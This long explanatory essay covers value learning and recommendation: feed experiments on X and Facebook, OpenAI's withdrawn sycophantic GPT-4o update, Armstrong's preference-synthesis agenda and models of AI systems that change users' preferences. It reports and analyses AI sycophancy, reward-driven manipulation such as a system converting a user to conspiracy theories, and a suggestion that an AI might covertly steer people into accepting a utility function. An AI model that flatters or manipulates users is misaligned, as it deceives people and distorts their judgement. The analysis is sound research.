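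Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithmic feed than with a feed of the latest tweets. But participants rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, a much weaker preference than we would expect if time spent measured what people wanted. They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the latest-tweets feed. The political tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and across the whole feed the algorithm's selection left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

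Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty per person, by that person's answers. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, almost entirely because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents and tweets that attacked their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's ten. Re-ranking these tweets by people's answers therefore removed some hostility but made the feed more one-sided. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that people would have welcomed.

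The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge for political posts, but weaker evidence that stated preference is the truer of the two. Participants judged about twenty tweets in a row for a survey, which involves little careful reflection. Milli and colleagues also note that stated preferences may not predict behaviour, or may reflect what people think a researcher wants to hear. Annotators' judgements of chatbot answers have the same weaknesses.

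Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, rather than asking about individual posts. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each user. The researchers then compared the rankings of these values on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted from among those accounts' posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

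Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked or shared tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply in order to object. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an algorithm that learns from replies could show an angry user more of what made her angry. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the algorithm would have the wrong planner, because it would treat an objection as a sign of approval. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation causally, and their data on it are thin, covering 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, when replies are only a small share of engagement.

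### Whether feeds change attitudes

A one-time audit can show that a feed doesn't match what people want, but to show that the feed has changed what they want, researchers have to assign people to different feeds and compare their preferences later.

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and found no detectable change in attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but there was no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports a companion experiment that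 replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the latest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that the companion experiment might have missed lasting effects of the algorithm, because its participants had already used the algorithm before the researchers switched it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks, so some people switched the algorithm off and others switched it on.

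Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved people towards more conservative opinions, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

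The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts. The asymmetry may also have arisen because the two groups differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they had actively chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but they accept that people who want more control over their feeds may also respond differently to what they see.

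Other researchers have re-ranked feeds themselves to test the effect of a particular kind of content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, a browser extension pushed such posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but this effect was gone by the final survey. People did not significantly change how much they used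 X, liked posts or shared them.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on X, Facebook and Reddit around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Over up to six months, the alternatives together narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, but the gap in the United States has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, so people who also used the mobile apps saw the alternative feeds only part of the time.

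Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, and people reported slightly worse experiences of social media overall. Dislike of the other party, time spent and enjoyment didn't rise and fall together. A platform that wanted to serve its users would have to decide how much each one matters.

Together, the experiments suggest that feeds can shift political attitudes slightly over weeks or months. The null results from 2020 still matter because they came from large samples and precise measurements, but they concern particular changes to the feeds of long-time users. None of the experiments could measure what happens when an algorithm changes everyone's feed at once and people start writing the posts it rewards.

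### New preferences, old preferences and new behaviour

The same survey answer can reflect different effects of a recommender system. Suppose a woman turns on the algorithm for her feed, sees many posts about crime, and after seven weeks names crime as her top political priority. The feed may have changed her preferences, so that she now cares more about safety. Or she may always have cared about both crime and housing without ranking them, and the posts brought crime to mind when she answered the survey. In that case, the feed selected among concerns she already had. Or her preferences may be the same, and she names crime because she now believes it is rising.

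Engagement data are even less informative. In the two-system model, the user's visits lengthen from 5 items to 9 because the platform has found content that hooks her more often, although nothing about her has changed. Longer visits, or more clicks on crime stories, are therefore not by themselves evidence that a user's values have changed. Formal work on the incentive to influence users examines whether a system would gain from changing them, not whether it has done so.

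Some of the measures are closer to values than others. Opinions about the Trump investigations or the war in Ukraine depend heavily on what people believe has happened. Warmth towards the other party is more like a preference, but it can also depend on beliefs about what its supporters are like. Piccardi and colleagues measured it the day after their experiment ended, so their result doesn't show whether a two-degree change lasts.

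Elster's test for adaptive preferences asks whether a change reverses when the person's circumstances do. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse people's opinions. This does not establish that they had learned something, because the accounts they followed kept supplying similar posts, so their circumstances had not fully reversed. Quitting a platform altogether is a better test. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, so at least part of their hostility seems to have depended on continued exposure. But people who leave also lose a source of news, so their beliefs may have changed along with their feelings.

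As in the charity example, an experimenter could help separate beliefs from values by stipulating the facts, here that crime is stable. If the woman ranked crime and housing on that assumption before the posts began and again some weeks after they stopped, her rankings would also show whether any change lasted.

### A chatbot trained on approval

Chatbots can learn from their users' reactions, much as feeds do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

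OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

For example, suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the approval signal gives the candid answer 0 and the flattering one 2. If training adds the approval score at a weight of 0.4, the candid answer still wins by 2 points to 1.8. At a weight of 0.6, it loses by 2 points to 2.2. The user's preferences and the quality of the two answers are the same in both cases.

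OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging partly by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A trial that relies on users' immediate approval is unlikely to reveal sycophancy in a model that has learned to win that approval. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

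This is a clear case of a developer trusting users' recorded approval over other evidence about what was good for them. We can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures that would separate their effects. There is also no sign that users' preferences changed. People may have liked agreeable answers all along, and the model learned more ways to give them through training.

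### How flattering advice affects judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments comparing a flattering model with a less flattering one as sources of advice about conflicts with other people. People who received the flattering advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The effect appeared across a broad range of people, not only those who were vulnerable or inexperienced with technology.

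The researchers also compared the models' advice and found that the flattering model's was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This suggests that a man who decides not to apologise to his sister after such advice may value the relationship as much as ever but not have thought about how she sees the quarrel. His decision is not necessarily a mistake, since he may have been in the right. What he says he intends to do after the conversation also may not predict what he does a week later.

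The more worrying result for value learning is that participants rated the flattering model's responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. In the two-system model, the reflective system decides whether to return, so a platform that does its users enough harm eventually loses them. But this safeguard works only if people can accurately judge what they gain from each visit. The man who doesn't apologise may lose touch with his sister and still recommend the chatbot, and a developer who counted his return visits would conclude that the advice had helped him.

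## Combining conflicting preferences into one utility function

Clicks, return visits and approval ratings can mislead a developer about what people want. In his 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong looked for evidence in people's thoughts instead. He proposed collecting the many small preferences a person has at one moment and combining them into a single utility function. This function serves the same purpose as a consistent reward function, but it scores whole histories of the world and of the person, so it can include preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead.

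Armstrong's procedure builds a single utility function from a person's conflicting preferences. He doesn't think such a function already exists in anyone's head, and he aims only for an adequate one because he thinks people's preferences are too messy for an ideal one.

### Finding preferences in thought

The utility function is built from partial preferences, which are comparisons someone makes in thought between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I were rich". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting her judgement.

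Treating these comparisons as her values is a normative assumption, as Armstrong says. It avoids the Occam's razor theorem because mental models aren't behaviour. He defends the assumption by pointing out that when people knowingly lie about what they want, their words differ from their thoughts. The defence is weaker for people who mislead themselves. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments weren't lying when they praised the face they had rejected, and a learner that read their thoughts at that moment might have concluded that they preferred it.

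A person thinks about very little at any moment, so the learner has to ask questions. Armstrong would use one-step hypotheticals, which are brief descriptions of an imagined situation. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" would qualify, but a long story that could sway the person would not. The best answers come from a single mental model. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether to sacrifice a life to save a holy relic. Someone might answer only that no object is worth a life, or only that something millions have worshipped is worth losing a few lives. If they weigh both considerations, their answer combines several partial preferences, and the learner has to recognise that.

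These restrictions address two of the four defects Armstrong found in human values. Values are changeable, so the procedure covers only a short period, in which they should hardly change. They are also manipulable, so the questions are short, and Armstrong relies on separate work to remove the learner's incentive to rig the answers. But even a short question can influence the answer, as the anchoring experiments showed. Armstrong partly allows for this in a later example by wording the same question in many ways and recording how much the answers vary. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he expects answers to such questions to contradict each other more than answers to ordinary questions, but he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

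The learner also has to work out what a thought is about, a problem known as symbol grounding. Armstrong would test this by checking predictions. If a pattern of brain activity is labelled "hunger", it should predict that the person will eat, and the label is wrong if it predicts something else. He expects this half of the project to depend heavily on neuroscience, though an AI might infer some mental models indirectly, for example from what people say when they have no reason to lie.

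### From fragments to a function

A preference about one film and one friend doesn't cover most other situations, so human values are underdefined. Armstrong would use machine learning to group similar partial preferences and extend them to more situations. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in every possible world, though it would still cover only the violence and theft in those worlds.

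Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that three of the defects in human preferences were relatively easy to deal with, but the fourth, that preferences are undefined in unfamiliar situations, was not. Suppose a dubious politician wins an election and starts to behave like a dictator. A citizen may be unable to say whether this is tyranny, which she should resist, or ordinary democracy, which she should put up with, because it has features of both and she has never considered such a case. A powerful AI could create far stranger situations. Armstrong therefore gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, and he suggests a slight penalty for situations in which a person's concepts no longer clearly apply.

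The last defect is that a person's preferences can contradict each other. Armstrong would put the extended preferences on a common scale, weight each by how strongly the person feels about it, and add them up. He thinks preferences are rarely completely opposed, so the sum will usually favour a compromise. For example, an altruist with violent urges might do charity work and play aggressive online games.

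*Full toy model for preference learning*, a post from October 2019, applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin by 20 points. But it also prefers the right bin to the floor by 12 points and the floor to the wrong bin by 12, which implies a difference of 24. The formula assigns 10.46 points to the right bin, 0 to the floor and −10.46 to the wrong bin, a difference of about 21 between the bins.

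The formula also scores situations that the preferences don't compare. The robot dislikes each step an egg takes along the conveyor belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. When no comparison connects two groups of situations, the formula gives both groups the same average score. An egg at the start of the belt therefore gets a positive score, although intuitively no position on the belt should. The formula would likewise score both careers for the graduate who can't rank law and philosophy, and nobody could tell from the finished function which numbers reflected her preferences and which came from the convention about averages.

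### How the choice of scale decides the outcome

Several reasonable ways of putting preferences on a common scale can lead to different decisions. Suppose a woman has a free Saturday, and she wants to see her brother as much as she wants to be outdoors.

| Option | Seeing her brother | Being outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch at his flat | 1 | 0 |
| A walk, with a short call to him | 0.05 | 1 |
| A walk without the call | 0 | 1 |
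| An afternoon at home | 0 | 0 |

One method puts every preference on the same scale, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. The scores in the table already use that scale, so the learner just adds them. The walk with a call totals 1.05 and lunch totals 1, so the walk ranks higher.

Another method rescales the preferences so that they all have the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The standard deviation is about 0.426 in the first column and 0.5 in the second. Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives lunch a total of about 2.35 and the walk with a call about 2.12, so lunch wins.

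Armstrong told the interviewer that he hadn't found a scale with all the formal properties one would want, but that several seemed acceptable. He was using one that scores each preference's best outcome as 1 and its average outcome as 0. If the average covers only these four options, the walk with a call wins by 0.71 to 0.

The list of options can also matter. Suppose her brother also offers tea at his flat, which is exactly as good as lunch in both respects. With equal standard deviations, the walk with a call now beats lunch by 2.14 to 2.07, so a second invitation from her brother makes the learner choose against visiting him. A comment on *Toy model piece #1* describes a similar problem in an early version of Armstrong's formula. Adding two copies of a world, each differing from the original in the position of one atom, reversed the ranking of two other worlds. That version gave all preferences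 the same weight, so it couldn't treat a preference about one atom as trivial. The robot's preferences have different weights, but that doesn't solve the problem of the second invitation.

If the woman can say how much time with her brother she would give up for an afternoon outdoors, her answer can set the scale. Armstrong agrees that a person's own exchange rates should ultimately decide how to combine her preferences. But she may have no such rate, like the person choosing between three flats, and then the result depends on which scale is chosen.

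### Preferences about preferences

People also have meta-preferences, such as "I want to be more generous". In Armstrong's procedure, these raise or lower the weights of other preferences. If the woman wants to be someone who puts family first, the learner gives more weight to seeing her brother. With equal ranges, 6% more weight is enough to make it choose lunch.

A meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences. Armstrong thinks that a vague wish to live by some formal standard shouldn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person. The imaginary robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter has a weight of 2, which is enough to eliminate its preferences about the belt, with weights of 2 and 1, and the odd scores they caused. Its wish to treat cubes and eggs alike has a weight of 1 and only reduces the 20-point preference to 19.

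Other meta-preferences concern the procedure itself. A philosopher might want abstract principles to count for more, and *Toy model #6* treats rationality as one way of resolving conflicts between lower-level preferences. Such meta-preferences risk creating loops. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. To prevent this, Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels, so that each can affect only preferences at lower levels, and he adds a default method so that the procedure always reaches an answer. He leaves open what to do with preferences that refer to themselves.

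Armstrong also treats preferences about one's own identity separately, because he thinks they are more fragile. Suppose that one future scores 9 for being a good friend and 1 for understanding physics, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first future by 10 to 9, even though it would mean almost giving up on physics. Armstrong suggests using something closer to the lower of the two scores, which favours the second future by 4 to 1. This default involves a judgement about which losses people can tolerate, although strong meta-preferences could override it.

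*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* questions how much of this influence people's meta-preferences should have. It warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so each additional level of meta-preferences could make the result less trustworthy. The Saturday example supports this concern because the extra 6% could come from a passing thought about family.

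### Why one function

Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for stability. When someone's preferences form a cycle, the order in which she is offered options decides what she ends up with, and Armstrong would rather settle such conflicts in advance. He also expects people who gain more control over their own minds to make themselves more consistent anyway, as he thinks some investment bankers already have. His other reason is that a utility function transfers easily to new situations.

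Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences don't capture the rich meaning of human values. A word like "cruel" both describes an act and ranks it below others. Some readers of the agenda also doubted that a utility function was the right way to represent values. Armstrong replied that a utility function can be as complicated as necessary. For example, it can give 1 to a life that obeys every moral rule and 0 to any other. It can even depend on the order in which someone encounters her options, if she wants that.

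Similarly, a utility function could reproduce the graduate's choices by making each job's score depend on what she had been offered before, but it couldn't represent her lack of a ranking. Money-pump arguments are also less conclusive against incomplete preferences than against cycles, so the need for stability is a better reason to remove contradictions than to fill gaps.

Stability may also be unwelcome. Armstrong accepts that people want to keep learning and improving morally, and that a fixed utility function allows only part of this. People can still learn facts, for instance, and act differently as a result, but he has no satisfactory account of how their basic values could improve without drifting at random.

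### Idealising the person instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on an idealised version of the person instead of a summary of her present preferences. An AI would act where people's idealised wishes agreed. The woman's idealised self would decide what to do on Saturday, perhaps after realising how lonely her brother was, so nobody would have to choose a scale.

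Armstrong fears that repeated idealisation would lead too far from the original person. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each improved version extends its compassion further, until one values insects as much as people. The next values rocks as much as people, and gets rid of humanity to protect the mountains. Each version approves of the next step, so nothing in the process signals when to stop.

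Consistency doesn't prevent this, because very simple values, including complete indifference, are easy to make consistent. Armstrong also argues that if people with very different values all ended up with similar ideals, the process would have thrown away most of what they cared about. That doesn't follow if the differences came from mistakes. People who make different errors in the same sum get the same answer once they correct them, and nothing of value is lost. Whether moral disagreements also come from mistakes is one of the main points that divide the two approaches.

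Armstrong's method has the opposite weakness, because it preserves bad values as well as good ones. It corrects factual errors. If a man wants to date a woman because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the method keeps his wish for happiness and respect and steers him away from her. But Armstrong accepts that a bigoted or selfish person would get a bigoted or selfish utility function.

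A commenter on *A theory of human values*, a post from March 2019, objects that the scheme would lock in people's values before anyone understood how philosophical reasoning works. The commenter would worry less if the learner were summarising the values of someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. Most people haven't thought much about how to revise their values, and a fanatic may have a strong meta-preference never to revise them. Coherent extrapolated volition could correct the fanatic, but only if the designers specify the idealisation well, a difficulty that full-information accounts share.

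### Values as feelings attached to concepts

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) had also proposed looking for values in the mind instead of in behaviour. Sotala suggests that values are concepts that group situations in which a person was rewarded in the past. The concepts become associated with good or bad feelings, and the person comes to value the situations for their own sake.

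Sotala objects that choices don't reveal the reasons behind them. In a test called Less Is More, children receive the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get only two, although they understand the rule. A learner that relied on their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

The reasons behind a preference also matter when circumstances change. American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited ownership of the air above their land, which would have let them forbid aeroplanes to cross it. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the decision made sense because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A learner that recorded only the old preference for unlimited ownership would have no basis for this judgement. Armstrong's partial preferences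 have the same problem unless the learner also records what the person cared about in each comparison.

The psychological evidence fits Sotala's definition but shows a difficulty with it. Feelings adapt to needs, as values should. Rats that normally dislike intense salt come to like it when they are short of salt. But feelings can spread too far. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start to dread zoos, and then any situation in which a friend might invite her to one. It seems wrong to conclude that she values not having such friends. Armstrong's approach can give the fear less weight if she would rather not have it. Sotala deals with compulsions by giving more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, but describes this as a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. Looking inside the mind therefore gives a learner more evidence, but someone still has to decide which thoughts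 and feelings count.

### Filling gaps and checking the answer

One early reader of Armstrong's agenda wanted positive conscious experiences to exist, but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. So the reader doubted that machine learning could extend this preference to every possible world, since people would have to do philosophy to extend it themselves. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. Symbol grounding that includes this problem is much harder than matching brain activity to hunger.

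Another reader pointed out that once developers have chosen a model of the person and a procedure, an AI has no "actual preferences" left to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

The lack of a correct answer also affects how much developers should design by hand. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares the agenda to early image recognition, in which researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power did better. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the comparison fails because people can check whether a program has recognised a picture, but have no correct list of values to check the result against. Designers therefore have to add their own safeguards,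 such as a bias against oversimplifying. The lack of a correct list is a good reason not to rely on data alone, but it also means no test can show whether the designers chose the right safeguards.

The person could at least inspect the result, but Armstrong expects people to reject whatever function a computer gives them, largely because a computer produced it. He has found no way to include this preference in the procedure. He suggests letting people help to construct their own functions, and also that, if a function were safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. Letting people change the function is better, because the procedure uses short questions to avoid shaping people's preferences, and manipulation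 would shape them.

### Whether a rough version would avoid disaster

Armstrong accepts that any utility function a real AI could compute might be very different from the ideal one, but argues that it would still avoid terrible outcomes. For example, an AI might consider ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain. We can easily see that most people's preferences don't support total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should be able to see that too.

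Armstrong makes a similar argument about small errors in the weights. Someone who is torn between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness can't say whether she is split 50/50 or 45/55. An AI might create a very different future for each split, but he thinks that if one isn't a disaster, the other shouldn't be either. The free Saturday example fits this argument, since lunch and the walk would both be pleasant.

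But an AI that adds preferences up will avoid a disaster only if the preferences against it outweigh the preferences for it. Suppose the AI finds a preference for company with a weight of 5 and six preferences for avoiding different kinds of emotional pain, each with a weight of 1. If ordinary life satisfies only the first and isolation satisfies only the other six, isolation scores higher, by 6 to 5. If the AI had grouped the six as one preference with a weight of 1, ordinary life would have scored higher, by 5 to 1. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on the grouping and the weights being roughly right.

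One reader objected that an AI's intelligence can't show that a procedure people designed separately will work well. Armstrong replied that his argument was only about how well an AI could approximate the ideal function. If that function is wrong, a more intelligent AI will only approximate the wrong function more closely.

The argument is strongest for familiar disasters, such as mass death or total loneliness, because most people have clear, strong preferences against them. It is much weaker for unfamiliar futures in which people's concepts no longer apply, and a powerful AI could create many of these. Armstrong recommends avoiding such futures and having someone check the finished function.

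The robot example shows that this caution isn't automatic. When strange objects start arriving on the belt, the robot can press a button to stop them. It has a reason to do so only if it still dislikes objects leaving the room on the belt, because otherwise it can ignore the strange objects. But its meta-preference that only the bins should matter had already removed that dislike, and with it the robot's reason to be careful.

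Armstrong estimated a 10% or slightly higher chance that this approach would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

### What researchers have built since

Little of the procedure has become working software. Armstrong followed the agenda with a series of short posts, some of which corrected the basic definitions. His first model of partial preferences could compare only two values of a feature at a time, so it couldn't express that the more people smile, the better. *Toy model piece #1* replaced it with a version that could, but a later note marks that one as obsolete too.

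The robot example is the most complete demonstration, but its author invented the robot after failing to find a suitable one in the machine learning literature. The preferences are also invented, and no learning algorithm groups them. The post assumes that an algorithm would recognise which differences in wording were noise. The example therefore shows that the steps can fit together, but provides no evidence that a learner could apply them to a person.

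Researchers outside the project have made more progress on the formal side. In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong suspected that he was reinventing something and asked what to search for. Computer scientists already had languages for preferences that hold "other things being equal". *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) gives efficient ways to find the best options from preferences stated this way. It assumes that people compare options by the most important feature first and use the next only to break ties. This avoids having to choose a scale, but the smallest difference in the most important feature then outweighs everything else.

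*An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, from 2022, develops the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people should use preferences about their preferences to resolve conflicts. It finds that requiring a single revised preference, instead of allowing several, rules out some appealing methods that stay as close as possible to the original preference. Armstrong's procedure also requires a single answer.

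Armstrong's later work focused on the defect he had called the hardest. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) discusses how an AI could sensibly extend a concept to new situations. Examples include extending the concept of mass after the discovery of special relativity, and the concept of a hot dog to an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread.

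## Choosing an objective when the AI can change preferences

Armstrong's procedure sets aside two problems that matter when an assistant stays with someone for years: the person's values change, and the assistant can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant was rewarded in training for keeping her satisfied, and learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

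### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, and gives each one its own reward function R_θ. An action can change the person as well as the world, so the model specifies the probability of both:

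P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges what happens, such as beliefs and moods. In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in that state, so a change in belief alone may change it. Each reward function also scores what the AI does while the person is in other cognitive states, so she can object now to how the AI will treat her after she stops objecting.

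In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the system leaves him alone. Normal Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each step, the first exposure subtracts 100 points from the total and each later one adds 100.

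| Steps | Total if the system leaves him alone | Total if it exposes him every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system's horizon is the number of steps it plans for. This system leaves Bob alone if its horizon is one or two steps, but with any longer horizon it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have refused this at the outset.

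A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because normal Bob wants never to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Bob as a conspiracy theorist always wants to be shown them.

The conclusion that converting Bob is best for him assumes that the numbers are right, that we can add up points felt at different times, and that 100 points means the same to both Bobs. Philosophers dispute the last two assumptions. Scoring also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. If normal Bob knew how the system would use the scores, he could score exposure at −10,000, and the theorist could answer with 20,000.

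Changing the story without changing the numbers can reverse our intuitions. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana hates the nudges, but energised Diana is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with energised Diana and with normal Bob, yet the two problems are mathematically identical. A rule that uses only the numbers therefore can't recommend nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. Even a designer who knows every reward function still needs a normative assumption.

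### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which are rules for scoring a whole history of what the system did and how the person changed. They test these objectives on Bob's case and several others, including one adapted from Parfit. In that case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, yet he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate living as a poet once he was doing it.

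| Objective | How it scores each step | What the system does to normal Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at that step | Exposes him, if the horizon exceeds two steps | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | By his reward function at the end | Exposes him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | By his reward function at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
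| Natural-shifts reward | By the reward functions he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but his preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | As for real-time reward, but with a horizon of one step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
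| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | By every reward function he could have, none of which may prefer inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward and final reward both give the system a reason to make people easier to please. Final reward is more dangerous for Bob because, in a single step, exposure turns him into a theorist, who then scores the exposure at 100. Each objective resembles a widely used method. Recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time add up people's reactions as they occur, which is close to real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators usually judge an answer after reading it, which is closer to final reward, so a model can gain by flattering or persuading them.

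Natural-shifts reward allows for the ways people would have changed anyway, but it rules out helping them become wiser than they would have been. It also doesn't protect Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant serves that ambition and makes him miserable. Constrained real-time reward prevents influence by definition, but in most of the examples the only policy it recommends is inaction. It would be a strange objective for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

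Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right reward function. Examples include coherent extrapolated volition and methods that correct for a person's biases. These methods need a normative assumption to determine which reward function is correct, and even a good choice can have side effects. A designer who chose the ambitious Derek's reward function would produce the unhappy poet.

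### How serving initial preferences locks them in

Scoring everything by a person's initial reward function gives the system no reason to make him easier to please, but it also commits the system to whatever preferences he had at the start. If the system learns Bob's preferences while he is normal, it leaves him alone, but if it first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow returns to normal, it converts him again, because the initial reward function gives 100 points for exposure and his new objections don't affect the total.

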